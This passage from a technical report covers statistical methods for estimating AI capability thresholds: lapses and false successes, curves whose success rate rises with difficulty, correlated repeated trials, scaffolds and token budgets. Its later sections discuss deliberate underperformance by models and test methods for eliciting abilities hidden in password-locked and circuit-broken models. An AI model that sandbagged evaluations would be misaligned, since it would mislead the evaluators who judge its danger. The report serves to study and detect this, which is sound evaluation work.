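$$\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau-\gamma}\right)^{\ln 2/k}$$

With $k=0.6$ and a false-success rate of $\gamma=0.2$, the 50% threshold is too high by a factor of 1.8. Lapses at the same rate make it too low by the same factor. For the three-in-a-row threshold, false successes make it too high by a factor of only 1.4, while lapses make it too low by a factor of 56. Thresholds for high target success rates are therefore much less sensitive to false successes than to lapses.

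The reverse holds for low targets. A developer worried about a system that succeeds even one time in five would want the 20% threshold. If 10% of the trials that should fail are false successes, the estimate of that threshold is 2.2 times too high. If the proportion is 20% or more, the observed success rate never falls to 20%, so the system seems able to do tasks of any length at least one time in five.

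A single false success also distorts a fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill point out that an unexpected success where the curve predicts almost none affects the fit as much as a lapse at the other end. Researchers can allow for both errors by fitting a rate for each. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, let the false-positive rate vary up to 5% and the lapse rate up to 1%. For AI systems, reading transcripts guards against false successes more reliably than fitting a false-positive rate.

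### Simulated and real observers

A simulation shows how a design behaves if real trials follow the assumed curve, but it cannot test whether they do. Manning and colleagues also tested 89 children and adults. Among the 70 with usable data, curves fitted to the QUEST data gave an average threshold of 0.93 degrees per second, compared with 1.19 for the staircase and 1.20 for fixed levels. Their simulations did not reproduce this pattern at any lapse rate. They suggest boredom, changing thresholds and answering habits as possible causes, none of which they had simulated.

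Another method for yes-or-no answers did well in simulation. *Assessment of psychophysical methods for measuring* reports that the method's average estimates were within about 12% of the true threshold after 25 simulated trials, even when observers often said they had seen something that was not there. With real observers, its estimates drifted away from those of a standard method as the trials went on, and still differed by about 26% after 100 trials.

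Lapses in real subjects may not be random, as they are in the simulations. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* proposes that apparent inattention can be a bias carried over from earlier trials. An AI system that starts each trial afresh has no such history, but its lapses can depend on the task. For example, a token budget that cuts off only the longest tasks violates Wichmann and Hill's assumption that lapses are equally likely at every difficulty level. The simulated curves also all fall steadily as tasks get harder, and only trials on real tasks can show whether an AI system's success rate does the same.

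## When success does not fall steadily with difficulty

All the designs so far assume that a system's success rate never rises as tasks get harder. Real results sometimes seem to contradict this, such as when a system fails most two-hour tasks but passes most four-hour ones. The tester must then check whether the success rate really rises, because if it does, the usual methods can produce a threshold that describes the system badly.

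### Four causes of an apparent reversal

Chance produces many reversals when trials are few. The example curve with a two-hour midpoint and a slope of $k=1$ falls everywhere, but if a tester runs three trials at each of its seven levels, there is a 62% chance that at least one level will have a higher pass rate than the next easier one. Flat stretches, like the one in the software-task data covered later, make reversals more likely. If two neighbouring levels both have a true success rate of 50% and each gets three trials, the harder one will have the higher pass rate 34% of the time.

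Even three failures at one level followed by three passes at the next are weak evidence that the harder level has the higher success rate. If the two levels had the same success rate and three of the six trials passed, all three passes would fall at the harder level one time in 20. A scale with seven levels has six neighbouring pairs in which this could happen.

The difficulty scale may also fit people but not the system. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 language models on 150 multiple-choice questions about the Arabic language. Three annotators rated each question easy, medium or hard by majority vote. The models' median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 58%, 50% and 73%. Zbib and colleagues suggest that the hard questions may use constructions common in training data, while the medium ones require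 kinds of reasoning that the models handle less well.

The reversal in the medians is small, though. With only 26 hard questions, each is worth 3.8 percentage points, so the rise from 50% to 54% amounts to about one question. Testing 35 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all answered the same 26 questions. Qwen answered 19 of the 26 correctly (73%), which is harder to attribute to luck, but it is a striking case among 35 models. The leading models' scores fell as expected, from 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones.

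Average success can rise with difficulty, even if it falls for every type of task, when the mix of types differs between difficulty levels. Suppose a system passes 60% of two-hour and 50% of four-hour programming tasks, but 20% of two-hour and 10% of four-hour network intrusions. If the two-hour set has one programming task and four intrusions, the average success rate is 28%. If the four-hour set has four programming tasks and one intrusion, it is 42%. *AraLingBench* may contain a similar effect, because accuracy on syntax fell steadily with difficulty while accuracy on morphology, the structure of words, did not.

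Finally, the system may really do better when a task becomes harder. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions worded like famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox. Adding irrelevant puzzle sentences tended to raise accuracy, most of all for OpenAI's o3. The extra sentences probably disguised the famous puzzle, so the model answered the simple question instead of applying the puzzle's complicated solution. A system that deliberately underperforms on some difficulty levels could produce a similar curve.

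Testers can't always distinguish a real reversal from a misordered scale. A tester could guarantee a falling curve by re-sorting the tasks by the system's own success rate. But the new scale would no longer measure human time, so the tester could not compare the result with a danger threshold stated in hours.

### Three designs on a curve with a dip

The following success rates belong to an imaginary system that does badly on tasks of one to two hours and recovers at four.

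| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

With linear interpolation between the difficulty levels, the success rate crosses 50% three times. It falls below 50% at about 45 minutes, rises above it at 2.8 hours and falls below it again at 6.1 hours.

An up-and-down staircase moves away from the rising crossing because the system usually fails at two hours, which leads to easier tasks, and usually passes at four hours, which leads to harder ones. A short staircase therefore settles near 45 minutes or near six hours, depending on where it starts. Among eight-trial staircases, 90% of those that start at 15 minutes never reach a four-hour task, and 79% of those that start at 16 hours never reach a one-hour task.

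Crossing the dip from the easy side takes 42 trials on average. After many hundreds of trials the starting level no longer matters, but the levels then average 1.4 hours, and the system passes only a quarter of tasks that long.

Bisection starts in the middle of the scale, at two hours. The system most likely fails there, so the tester discards everything harder, including the four-hour tasks that the system usually passes. The system then most likely passes at 30 minutes and fails at one hour, and the search ends between those levels. This happens 45% of the time with one trial per step and 74% of the time when the majority result of five trials decides each step. The extra trials make the search more consistent but don't reveal the other crossings. If the scale began at one hour instead of 15 minutes, the search would start at four hours and most likely end between four and eight. In both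 cases, the tester gets no warning that other crossings exist.

With equal numbers of trials at all seven levels, the best-fitting logistic curve has a midpoint of 1.8 hours and a shallow slope of 0.46 per doubling. It predicts 37% success on four-hour tasks, where the true rate is 80%. It also puts the 80% threshold at 14 minutes, although the system passes 80% of 30-minute tasks. Testers will see this mismatch if they plot the pass rates next to the curve, but will miss it if they report only the threshold and its error bar.

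### Pooling neighbouring levels

Isotonic regression finds the falling curve that best fits the data, without assuming a formula. In the usual method, pooling adjacent violators, the tester goes through the levels from easy to hard. When a level has a higher pass rate than the one before, the tester replaces both rates with their average, weighted by the number of trials. If that average is higher than the rate at the next easier level, the tester includes that level in the average too.

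Suppose the tester ran ten trials at each level and observed exactly the rates in the table. The first violation is at four hours, where the success rate rises from 20% to 80%. Pooling the two levels gives ten passes in 20 trials, or 50%. This is above the 30% at one hour, so the tester adds that level and gets 13 passes in 30 trials, or 43%. The pooled rate is between the 80% at 30 minutes and the 30% at eight hours, so the tester stops pooling.

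| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90% | 80% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Isotonic regression | 90% | 80% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 30% | 10% |
| Centered isotonic regression | 90% | 80% | | 43% | | 30% | 10% |

On the isotonic curve, the line from 30 minutes to one hour crosses 50% at 53 minutes. Centered isotonic regression puts the pool's single point at the weighted average of its three levels, two hours, so the line from 30 minutes reaches 50% at 93 minutes. The system's true pass rate at that length is about 24%.

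Oron and Flournoy (2017) justify the single point in *Centered Isotonic Regression* by treating a violation as a bias. If the true curve is strictly monotone, a reversal between two levels means chance has pushed at least one observed rate in the wrong direction. Giving both levels the same rate removes part of that error, and merging them into one point removes more. In their simulations with 20 trials spread over five levels, the two methods gave different estimates for nearly half of the response rates, and the centered version's mean squared error on those was about half as large.

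Every curve in these simulations was monotone, so the results don't show how either method performs when a curve reverses. Even without reversals, the centered version estimated response rates less accurately than the ordinary one on staircase-shaped curves. In sequential tests on those curves, its 90% intervals for the threshold contained the true value only about 75% of the time, even with 80 trials. On smoother curves, the intervals contained it about 80% of the time with 20 trials and about 92% with 80.

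Pooling is sensible when the evidence for a reversal is weak. If a system passes one of three trials at two hours and two of three at four, treating both levels as 50% loses little. The evidence is stronger in the ten-trial results. If the three pooled levels shared a success rate of 43%, a chi-squared test gives about a 1.5% chance of counts at least as uneven as 3, 2 and 8. That figure is slightly too low because the data determined which levels to pool, but it is still a reason to doubt that success falls steadily with difficulty. Isotonic regression always returns a curve that never rises, so the tester has to compare the pooled rates with the raw ones to notice the problem.

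### More reasoning, lower accuracy

Success can also rise and then fall as a model uses more computing. AISI treats a score as a lower bound while it is still rising with the token budget, but a score that has stopped rising, or has started to fall, may be a lower bound too. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that performance need not rise steadily with the budget. One cause they describe is the use of an imperfect scorer to pick the best of many attempts, because more attempts create more chances for a wrong answer to score highly and be picked.

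Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They found no such effect on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built their own tasks. In one, the model had to count two objects described among irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the researchers requested larger reasoning budgets. They called a trend "inverse" only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. If the intervals did overlap, they called it "noisy". Testers could use the same kind of rule when success appears to rise with difficulty.

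Mistakes may lead to longer reasoning, rather than the reverse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes one possible explanation, which is that a model that starts on a wrong path writes more while trying to recover. Some of the evidence from Gema and colleagues fits this. On the counting task with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers to the same questions, but it did not fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task fell in both cases, so this explanation can't account for all the results.

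Other researchers avoid this problem by stopping a single piece of reasoning at different points and asking for an answer at each. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found that stopping at the first correct answer improved accuracy by nearly 10% on average. This requires the answer key, and it also counts lucky guesses as correct. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because models lost a correct answer more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

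Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, asked for 16 answers at each stopping point. Averaged over six models, accuracy after full reasoning was 9.0 percentage points lower than at the best stopping point. This gap cannot be negative, because the end of the reasoning is one of the points compared, and part of it is due to chance. If true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, the best of 20 independent points would look about 23 percentage points better than the last by chance. Chance has less effect where a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so the gap may still be partly real.

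*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that one model's accuracy on 198 science questions peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions. It also describes a fall of 0.9 percentage points on 60 competition mathematics problems as a genuine decline, but that is about half a problem. The scores before and after this fall do not correspond to whole numbers of problems, although the model was supposed to give one fixed answer to each problem at every token budget.

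Accuracy often stays flat as reasoning gets longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that o4-mini's accuracy on factual questions barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning hurt performance until a different training method made it help. A reversal in one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that adding random noise to the weights of a model that conceals an ability can also make performance rise before it falls.

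Trying several budgets is therefore safer than relying on one very large one. A few trials at a moderate budget can show whether the largest budget lowers the score. If it does, the tester should choose the budget on a separate batch of trials, as with the rest of the setup.

### Checks that cost few trials

The simplest check is to run two staircases, one starting from each end of the scale. If the success rate falls steadily, they should meet. On the curve with the dip, two staircases of eight trials each will usually stay on opposite sides of it. This doubles the number of trials, but the tester can combine the results if the staircases agree.

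After a bisection, the tester can check for a second crossing by running just a few trials beyond the bracket. Suppose the search has ended between 30 minutes and one hour, and the tester runs one more trial at each of four, eight and 16 hours. On the curve with the dip, the system passes at least one of them 87% of the time. On a steadily falling logistic curve with a 45-minute threshold and a slope of $k=1$, it does so 12% of the time. A pass shows the tester where to run more trials, though it does not prove that there is a second crossing. Three trials at neighbouring levels would be less useful because they could all fall in the dip.

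The tester can guard against mixtures by including the same task types in the same proportions at every level. With three trials per level, that might mean one intrusion task, one programming task and one malware analysis task. If the results for one type clearly differ from the others, that type needs its own threshold. A few trials are rarely enough to estimate several thresholds, so the tester may have to focus on the type most relevant to the danger.

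If a reversal remains after these checks, the tester should read the transcripts from the difficulty levels on either side of it. A tool that broke only on the two-hour tasks would produce a dip, and so would a leaked answer that inflated the four-hour results. Zbib and colleagues also recommend testing difficulty labels on representative models as well as people, which could reveal a misordered scale before an expensive evaluation begins.

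### Which crossing matters for danger

Suppose all the tasks in the example are network intrusions, and the developer's danger threshold is a 50% success rate on four-hour intrusions. The system passes 80% of the four-hour tasks, so it is over the threshold, but the estimates from most of the methods are well below it.

| Method | Reported 50% threshold |
|---|---|
| Short staircase from 15 minutes | near 45 minutes |
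| Bisection, most likely result | between 30 minutes and 1 hour |
| Isotonic regression | 53 minutes |
| Centered isotonic regression | 93 minutes |
| Fitted logistic curve | 1.8 hours |
| Short staircase from 16 hours | near 6 hours |

For this developer, the crossing at the hardest level matters most. An attacker needs a system that succeeds at the task they are attempting, not at every shorter task, and can choose the kind of task the system does best. The hardest level passed therefore deserves more weight than the first level failed. A pass is also stronger evidence than a failure. In the earlier example of one-sided noise, one pass offset about three failures.

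The hardest task that a system passes once is a poor estimate of a threshold because, like the limiting stimulus in explosives tests, it depends on how many trials the tester runs. If each trial on a task that is too hard for the system has a 2% chance of a false success, 20 such trials have a 33% chance of producing at least one. A tester who sees an isolated pass should check the transcript for cheating and then run fresh tasks at the same level. If the system keeps passing, the tester should compare the success rate at that level with the danger threshold, even if the system fails easier tasks.

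Failures at easier levels still matter when an attack has several stages. The system passes the two-hour tasks 20% of the time and the four-hour tasks 80% of the time, so it would complete an attack with one stage like each only 16% of the time, assuming the stages are independent. If a human attacker can do the two-hour stage, the system only has to complete the four-hour stage, which it would do 80% of the time.

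## Experiments on elicitation noise in language models

Experiments on language models show how noisy trials are in practice, whereas in a simulation the researcher sets the noise. Some researchers repeat the same tasks under one setup, some change the setup but keep the model, and others hide an ability in a model to see how much of it they can recover. Running more trials reduces run-to-run noise, but it does not correct for a poor setup or reveal a hidden ability.

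### Repeated runs under one setup

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They ran the models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. An agent's best and worst scores over the whole set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though its setup was the same in every run.

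Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The spread between runs was no smaller at temperature zero, even though the model should then always pick the most likely word and repeat itself exactly. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause tiny differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then try different solutions.

Averaging over 500 tasks hides how much results vary on single tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks per run with the scaffold from its training. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The tasks therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for this model, but there are many it solves only some of the time.

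The model's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With 20 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 7.5 points, so one run could easily give 27% and the next 42%. Dangerous capability evaluations often have about that many tasks, or fewer.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured how closely repeated runs agree. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks and left out runs that broke down for technical reasons. The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so the within-task correlation was

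$$r = \frac{0.143}{0.143 + 0.040} = 0.78$$

The scores include partial credit, but using only passes and failures gives a similar value. Most tasks got nearly the same score on every run, and the variation came from a minority of tasks. Of the 24 tasks that the model passed at least once, it passed 12 on every run.

Five runs per task were too few to show reliably which tasks were stable. In the first round of runs, results for 25% of the 87 tasks varied between pass, partial credit and fail. Sediqin and colleagues then ran 50 of the 87 tasks five more times with the same configuration. They expected about 13 to be unstable, but 23 (46%) were. Across five models, the share of unstable tasks ranged from 18% to 46%.

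They also found that a recorded pass tends to be a lucky run. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the models passed 180 tasks on the first run but failed 68 of those in at least one of five runs. A tester who sees one pass on a hard task should therefore expect a lower success rate on reruns, even if the pass was genuine.

The correlation depends on both the model and the test. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran up to 64 trials per question on GAIA, a test that requires web searches and other tools. On the hardest of its three levels, GPT-4o passed 6.6% of trials with a correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 passed 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. On the two easier levels, GPT-5's correlation was about 0.75. The hardest level has only 26 questions, so its figures are rough.

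Mustahsan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 trials per question to get a stable estimate of the correlation on the more structured tasks, and at least 32 on the complex ones. A tester with three trials per task cannot measure it and has to use a value from similar tests. Some of the agreement between trials may also come from the time limit. They counted any run longer than two minutes as a failure, so a question that always takes longer than that fails every trial, even if the model could have answered it with more time.

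Rerunning an agent with the same setup can change its results more than changing the setup does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, and let them use specialist models. They varied the information in the prompt, the reasoning mode, the instructions to check answers, the time limit and the size of the language model, and ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task.

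Among serious attempts at the three tasks where the specialist model was the better choice, about 54% of the variance in scores came from variation between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% came from differences between configurations, including model size. Including every completed run raised the share from repetition to about 61%. A tester who tries two configurations once each therefore learns little about which is better.

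### What repeated trials are worth

Suppose a tester runs $n$ trials on one task to learn about the success rate on all tasks of that difficulty. Each trial has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have covariance $r\sigma^2$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

Independent trials would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the $n$ correlated trials are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

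independent ones. With $r = 0.78$, eight trials on one task carry as much information as 1.2 independent trials. The limit as $n$ grows is $1/r$, or 1.3, so a thousand trials on that task would add almost nothing.

This greatly weakens the evidence from a run of failures. Five independent failures put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 45%. If all five are on one task and $r = 0.78$, the bound rises to about 92%. This figure and the next assume that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 100%.

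Majority votes also lose their value when the trials repeat one task. With a 30% error rate per trial, the majority of five independent trials is wrong 16% of the time, but the majority of five trials on one task is wrong almost 30% of the time. A bisection that repeats one task at each step is therefore hardly more reliable than one that runs a single trial per step.

The correlation of 0.78 is probably too high for tasks of equal difficulty, because Sediqin and colleagues mixed easy and hard tasks, and some of the agreement between runs reflects that mixture. On the earlier example curve, equal numbers of tasks at the seven levels would give a correlation of 0.46 even if every task at a given level were equally hard for the system. Removing that part from 0.78 leaves roughly 0.6, and eight trials on one task would then be worth about 1.5 independent trials. These last two figures are illustrative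 because the curve is assumed, but any scale that sorts tasks by difficulty should lower the correlation within each level.

### More tasks or more repeats

The table shows the number of independent trials equivalent to 24 trials at one difficulty level, for different ways of dividing the 24 between tasks.

| Division of 24 trials | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.78$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tasks, 1 trial each | 24 | 24 | 24 |
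| 12 tasks, 2 trials each | 18.5 | 16 | 13.5 |
| 8 tasks, 3 trials each | 15 | 12 | 9.4 |
| 3 tasks, 8 trials each | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

If the tester has enough tasks, one trial on each is always best. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 trials and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

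A tester who ignores the correlation between attempts at the same task will report too small an error bar. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks with widely varying success rates. The overall pass rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3. Adding more attempts steadily shrank the standard error that assumed independence, but the grouped one stayed near the limit set by having only 20 tasks.

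The smaller figure isn't much use for anything else either. The uncertainty in the average success rate on just those 20 tasks is a third figure, the within-task part alone, which was 2.0 points and falls towards zero as attempts accumulate. That can be the right figure when those particular tasks matter, for example if one simulated network closely copies a real target. But danger thresholds usually concern a kind of task, so the uncertainty has to include untested tasks.

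All of this counts only trials, but new tasks cost money as well. Suppose making and timing a new task costs as much as $c$ trials. For a fixed total cost, the variance is lowest when the number of trials per task is about

$$T = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

With $r = 0.78$, this gives two trials per task if a task costs as much as 20 trials, and five if it costs as much as 100. Hard tasks can easily be that expensive when a run costs about $10 and timing one skilled person takes two days. Several repeats per task are then reasonable, and they also help the tester notice tools that break only some of the time. When the tasks already exist, the tester has little reason to repeat any before using them all.

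Repeated trials are also needed to find out what happens when someone keeps trying. A system with a 5% success rate on a task will fail five trials in a row 77% of the time, which could make it look incapable of the task. But an attacker who could make 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reduces this error by analysing all the tasks together. It assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution or a mixture of up to four beta distributions, and fits this distribution to the pass counts from every task. Because the fitted distribution allows for tasks whose true success rate is low but not zero, it can predict results over many more attempts than the tester ran.

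The method was tested on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded answers each. It used five answers per question to predict two quantities over 60 attempts: the chance that all 60 would succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60. Using each question's observed pass rate directly gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points, and the fitted distribution reduced these to between 1.4 and 6.6. It performed best on the largest set, with 3,600 questions.

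An evaluation of dangerous capabilities is more like the smallest sets used by Tironi and colleagues, which have 30 questions. On one of these sets, the 95% intervals from five trials per question contained the reference value for all 20 models, but the intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. Tironi and colleagues advise testers to use ordinary counts once they have run as many trials as the number of attempts they are asking about, because the counts were more accurate at that point. They did not test the method on agents.

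Some evaluations aim to find events rather than estimate their rate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji, 2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an airline service agent, using a rule that favoured scenarios where the agent had already failed or where a failure would do more harm. With 50 trials, the rule found 86% of the failures it could have found, weighted by harm, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could use a similar rule to search for passes. The resulting pass rate would be too high, because the rule would favour tasks that had already produced passes, so estimating the threshold would require a separate batch of trials.

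### Changing the setup with the model held fixed

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness can lower a model's score without removing the randomness. On the simpler of the two scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at a temperature of 0, about a third fewer. Temperature made no clear difference for another model, Devstral-2.

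General-purpose scaffolds may differ less than people expect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's own simple scaffolds understated what models can do. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with both METR's scaffold and the developer's commercial one, which Anthropic and OpenAI have each optimised for their own models. When the data were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

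These results can't exclude a moderate gain. The researcher thought that small changes to the commercial scaffolds, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user, which suggests that a scaffold built for conversation doesn't quite suit an unattended test. The researcher also read transcripts from tasks where the commercial scaffolds did unexpectedly badly, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

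Scaffolds with task-specific knowledge can make a much larger difference. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine weaknesses in a program and asked a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters) to find them. The system found all nine when it had a full set of handmade search tools and known attack patterns, but without these it confirmed none of them by crashing the program.

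This is hard to call elicitation, because most of the ability came from the people who built the tools. Still, an attacker could build them too, so testing only the bare model would miss a real danger. Riegler and colleagues also cite a study in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. METR probably found so little difference partly because it compared scaffolds that skilled teams had already refined.

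In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, the information in the prompt mattered most. Replacing a bare task description with full instructions changed the average result by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Changing the time limit shifted it by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and telling the agent to check its work shifted it by about 0.1. Giving agents a tool that scored their answers improved the results, but few testers could offer a tool with access to the correct answers. When the experimenters switched to Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most, so the best setup may depend on the model.

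One of the four tasks shows how a scaffold can hide an ability. The task consisted of astronomy questions, and the specialist model supplied with it was worse at them than the language model. The language model answered 97% correctly on its own. When it ran as an agent with access to the specialist model, it used that model in nearly every run, and its average fell to 69%.

Success rates also vary with the wording of the prompt. Tironi and colleagues estimate the distribution of success rates across prompts by applying their method to prompts instead of tasks. With only 300 answers to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the estimated distribution was off by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for a similar method. For dangerous capabilities, the upper end of that distribution matters more than its average, because a determined user can keep looking for a prompt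 that works.

Raising token budgets has produced some of the largest measured gains. When AISI raised the cap on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14. This increase of 2.8 doublings is about four times the standard error of the eight-trial staircase described earlier. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

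Performance on simulated network attacks also depends on the number of tokens used. AISI compared seven models and found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement.

By contrast, when METR raised the token budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon barely moved. The two findings are compatible if 8 million tokens were already enough for most of METR's tasks, whereas 2.5 million cut off many of AISI's. AISI also reported the 80% threshold, which is much more sensitive to lapses than the 50% one. The kind of task also matters. AISI found gains of about 25% on software tasks from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but on a set of healthcare questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens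 help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

A score can also stay flat as the token budget grows because of the evaluation protocol, the rules for how an agent may use its budget. For instance, an agent that stops after its first answer cannot benefit from a larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators publish the protocol and report capability as a function of compute, rather than as a single score at one budget.

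AISI keeps a low cap in some tests because, without it, recent models pass so many of the narrow cybersecurity tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The cap and a simple scaffold lower every model's score but keep the scores comparable, so they work for tracking progress between models. But a developer who needs to know whether a system has reached a danger threshold needs the result at a high budget, even if it shows only that the system passes nearly everything.

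Fine-tuning can raise the success rate on a single attempt without greatly extending what a model can do. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards successful attempts. Fine-tuning raised its single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points across five business settings. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts did not differ significantly, and over 20 attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. An attacker who can retry easily may therefore get much of the benefit without fine-tuning.

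### Models with a known hidden ability

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows how much of a model's ability the setup has missed. Researchers can find out by hiding an ability themselves. In 2024, researchers introduced password-locked models, which are fine-tuned to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers without the password.

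Later experiments compare more methods and use locks that are harder to break. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested four locked versions of the language model Mistral. Two had ordinary password locks. The other two were "circuit-broken", meaning that further training disrupted the model's internal activity when the password was missing. The table gives the accuracy each method reached without the password. For methods that alter the model's weights, the ranges show the spread over five repetitions.

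| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% ± 3 | 16% ± 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% ± 12 | 21% ± 11 | 55% ± 5 | 34% ± 11 |
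| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% ± 17 | 18% ± 4 | 58% ± 2 | 29% ± 11 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% ± 1 | 52% ± 2 | 57% ± 3 | 39% ± 6 |

No method did best on all four models. On the password-locked models, worked examples recovered far more than fine-tuning did, but on the circuit-broken base model they recovered less than half as much. The paper's own method, adjusting selected attention heads, came within about six points of the best result on every model. A tester using only one of the other five methods would have badly underestimated at least one of the four models. Adding noise to the weights, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* suggested might reveal a concealed ability, was the weakest method on every model.

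Fine-tuning also gave very different results from one repetition to the next. The mean was 28% with a spread of 17 points, so a single run could suggest that the model had almost no hidden ability or a good deal of it. More trials on the resulting model would not help, because they would only measure that run more precisely. The tester would have to repeat the fine-tuning itself, which costs much more.

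*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports better results from fine-tuning. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered about as much of the hidden ability as grafting, a method that changes a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. The two papers may have trained their models differently, so their results do not show how well fine-tuning works in general.

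The same paper tested grafting on three locked models released by other researchers. Grafting recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between the scores with and without the password on two versions of Mistral, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. Changing the internal activity in a random direction recovered about 0%, so the gains did not come from merely disturbing the model.

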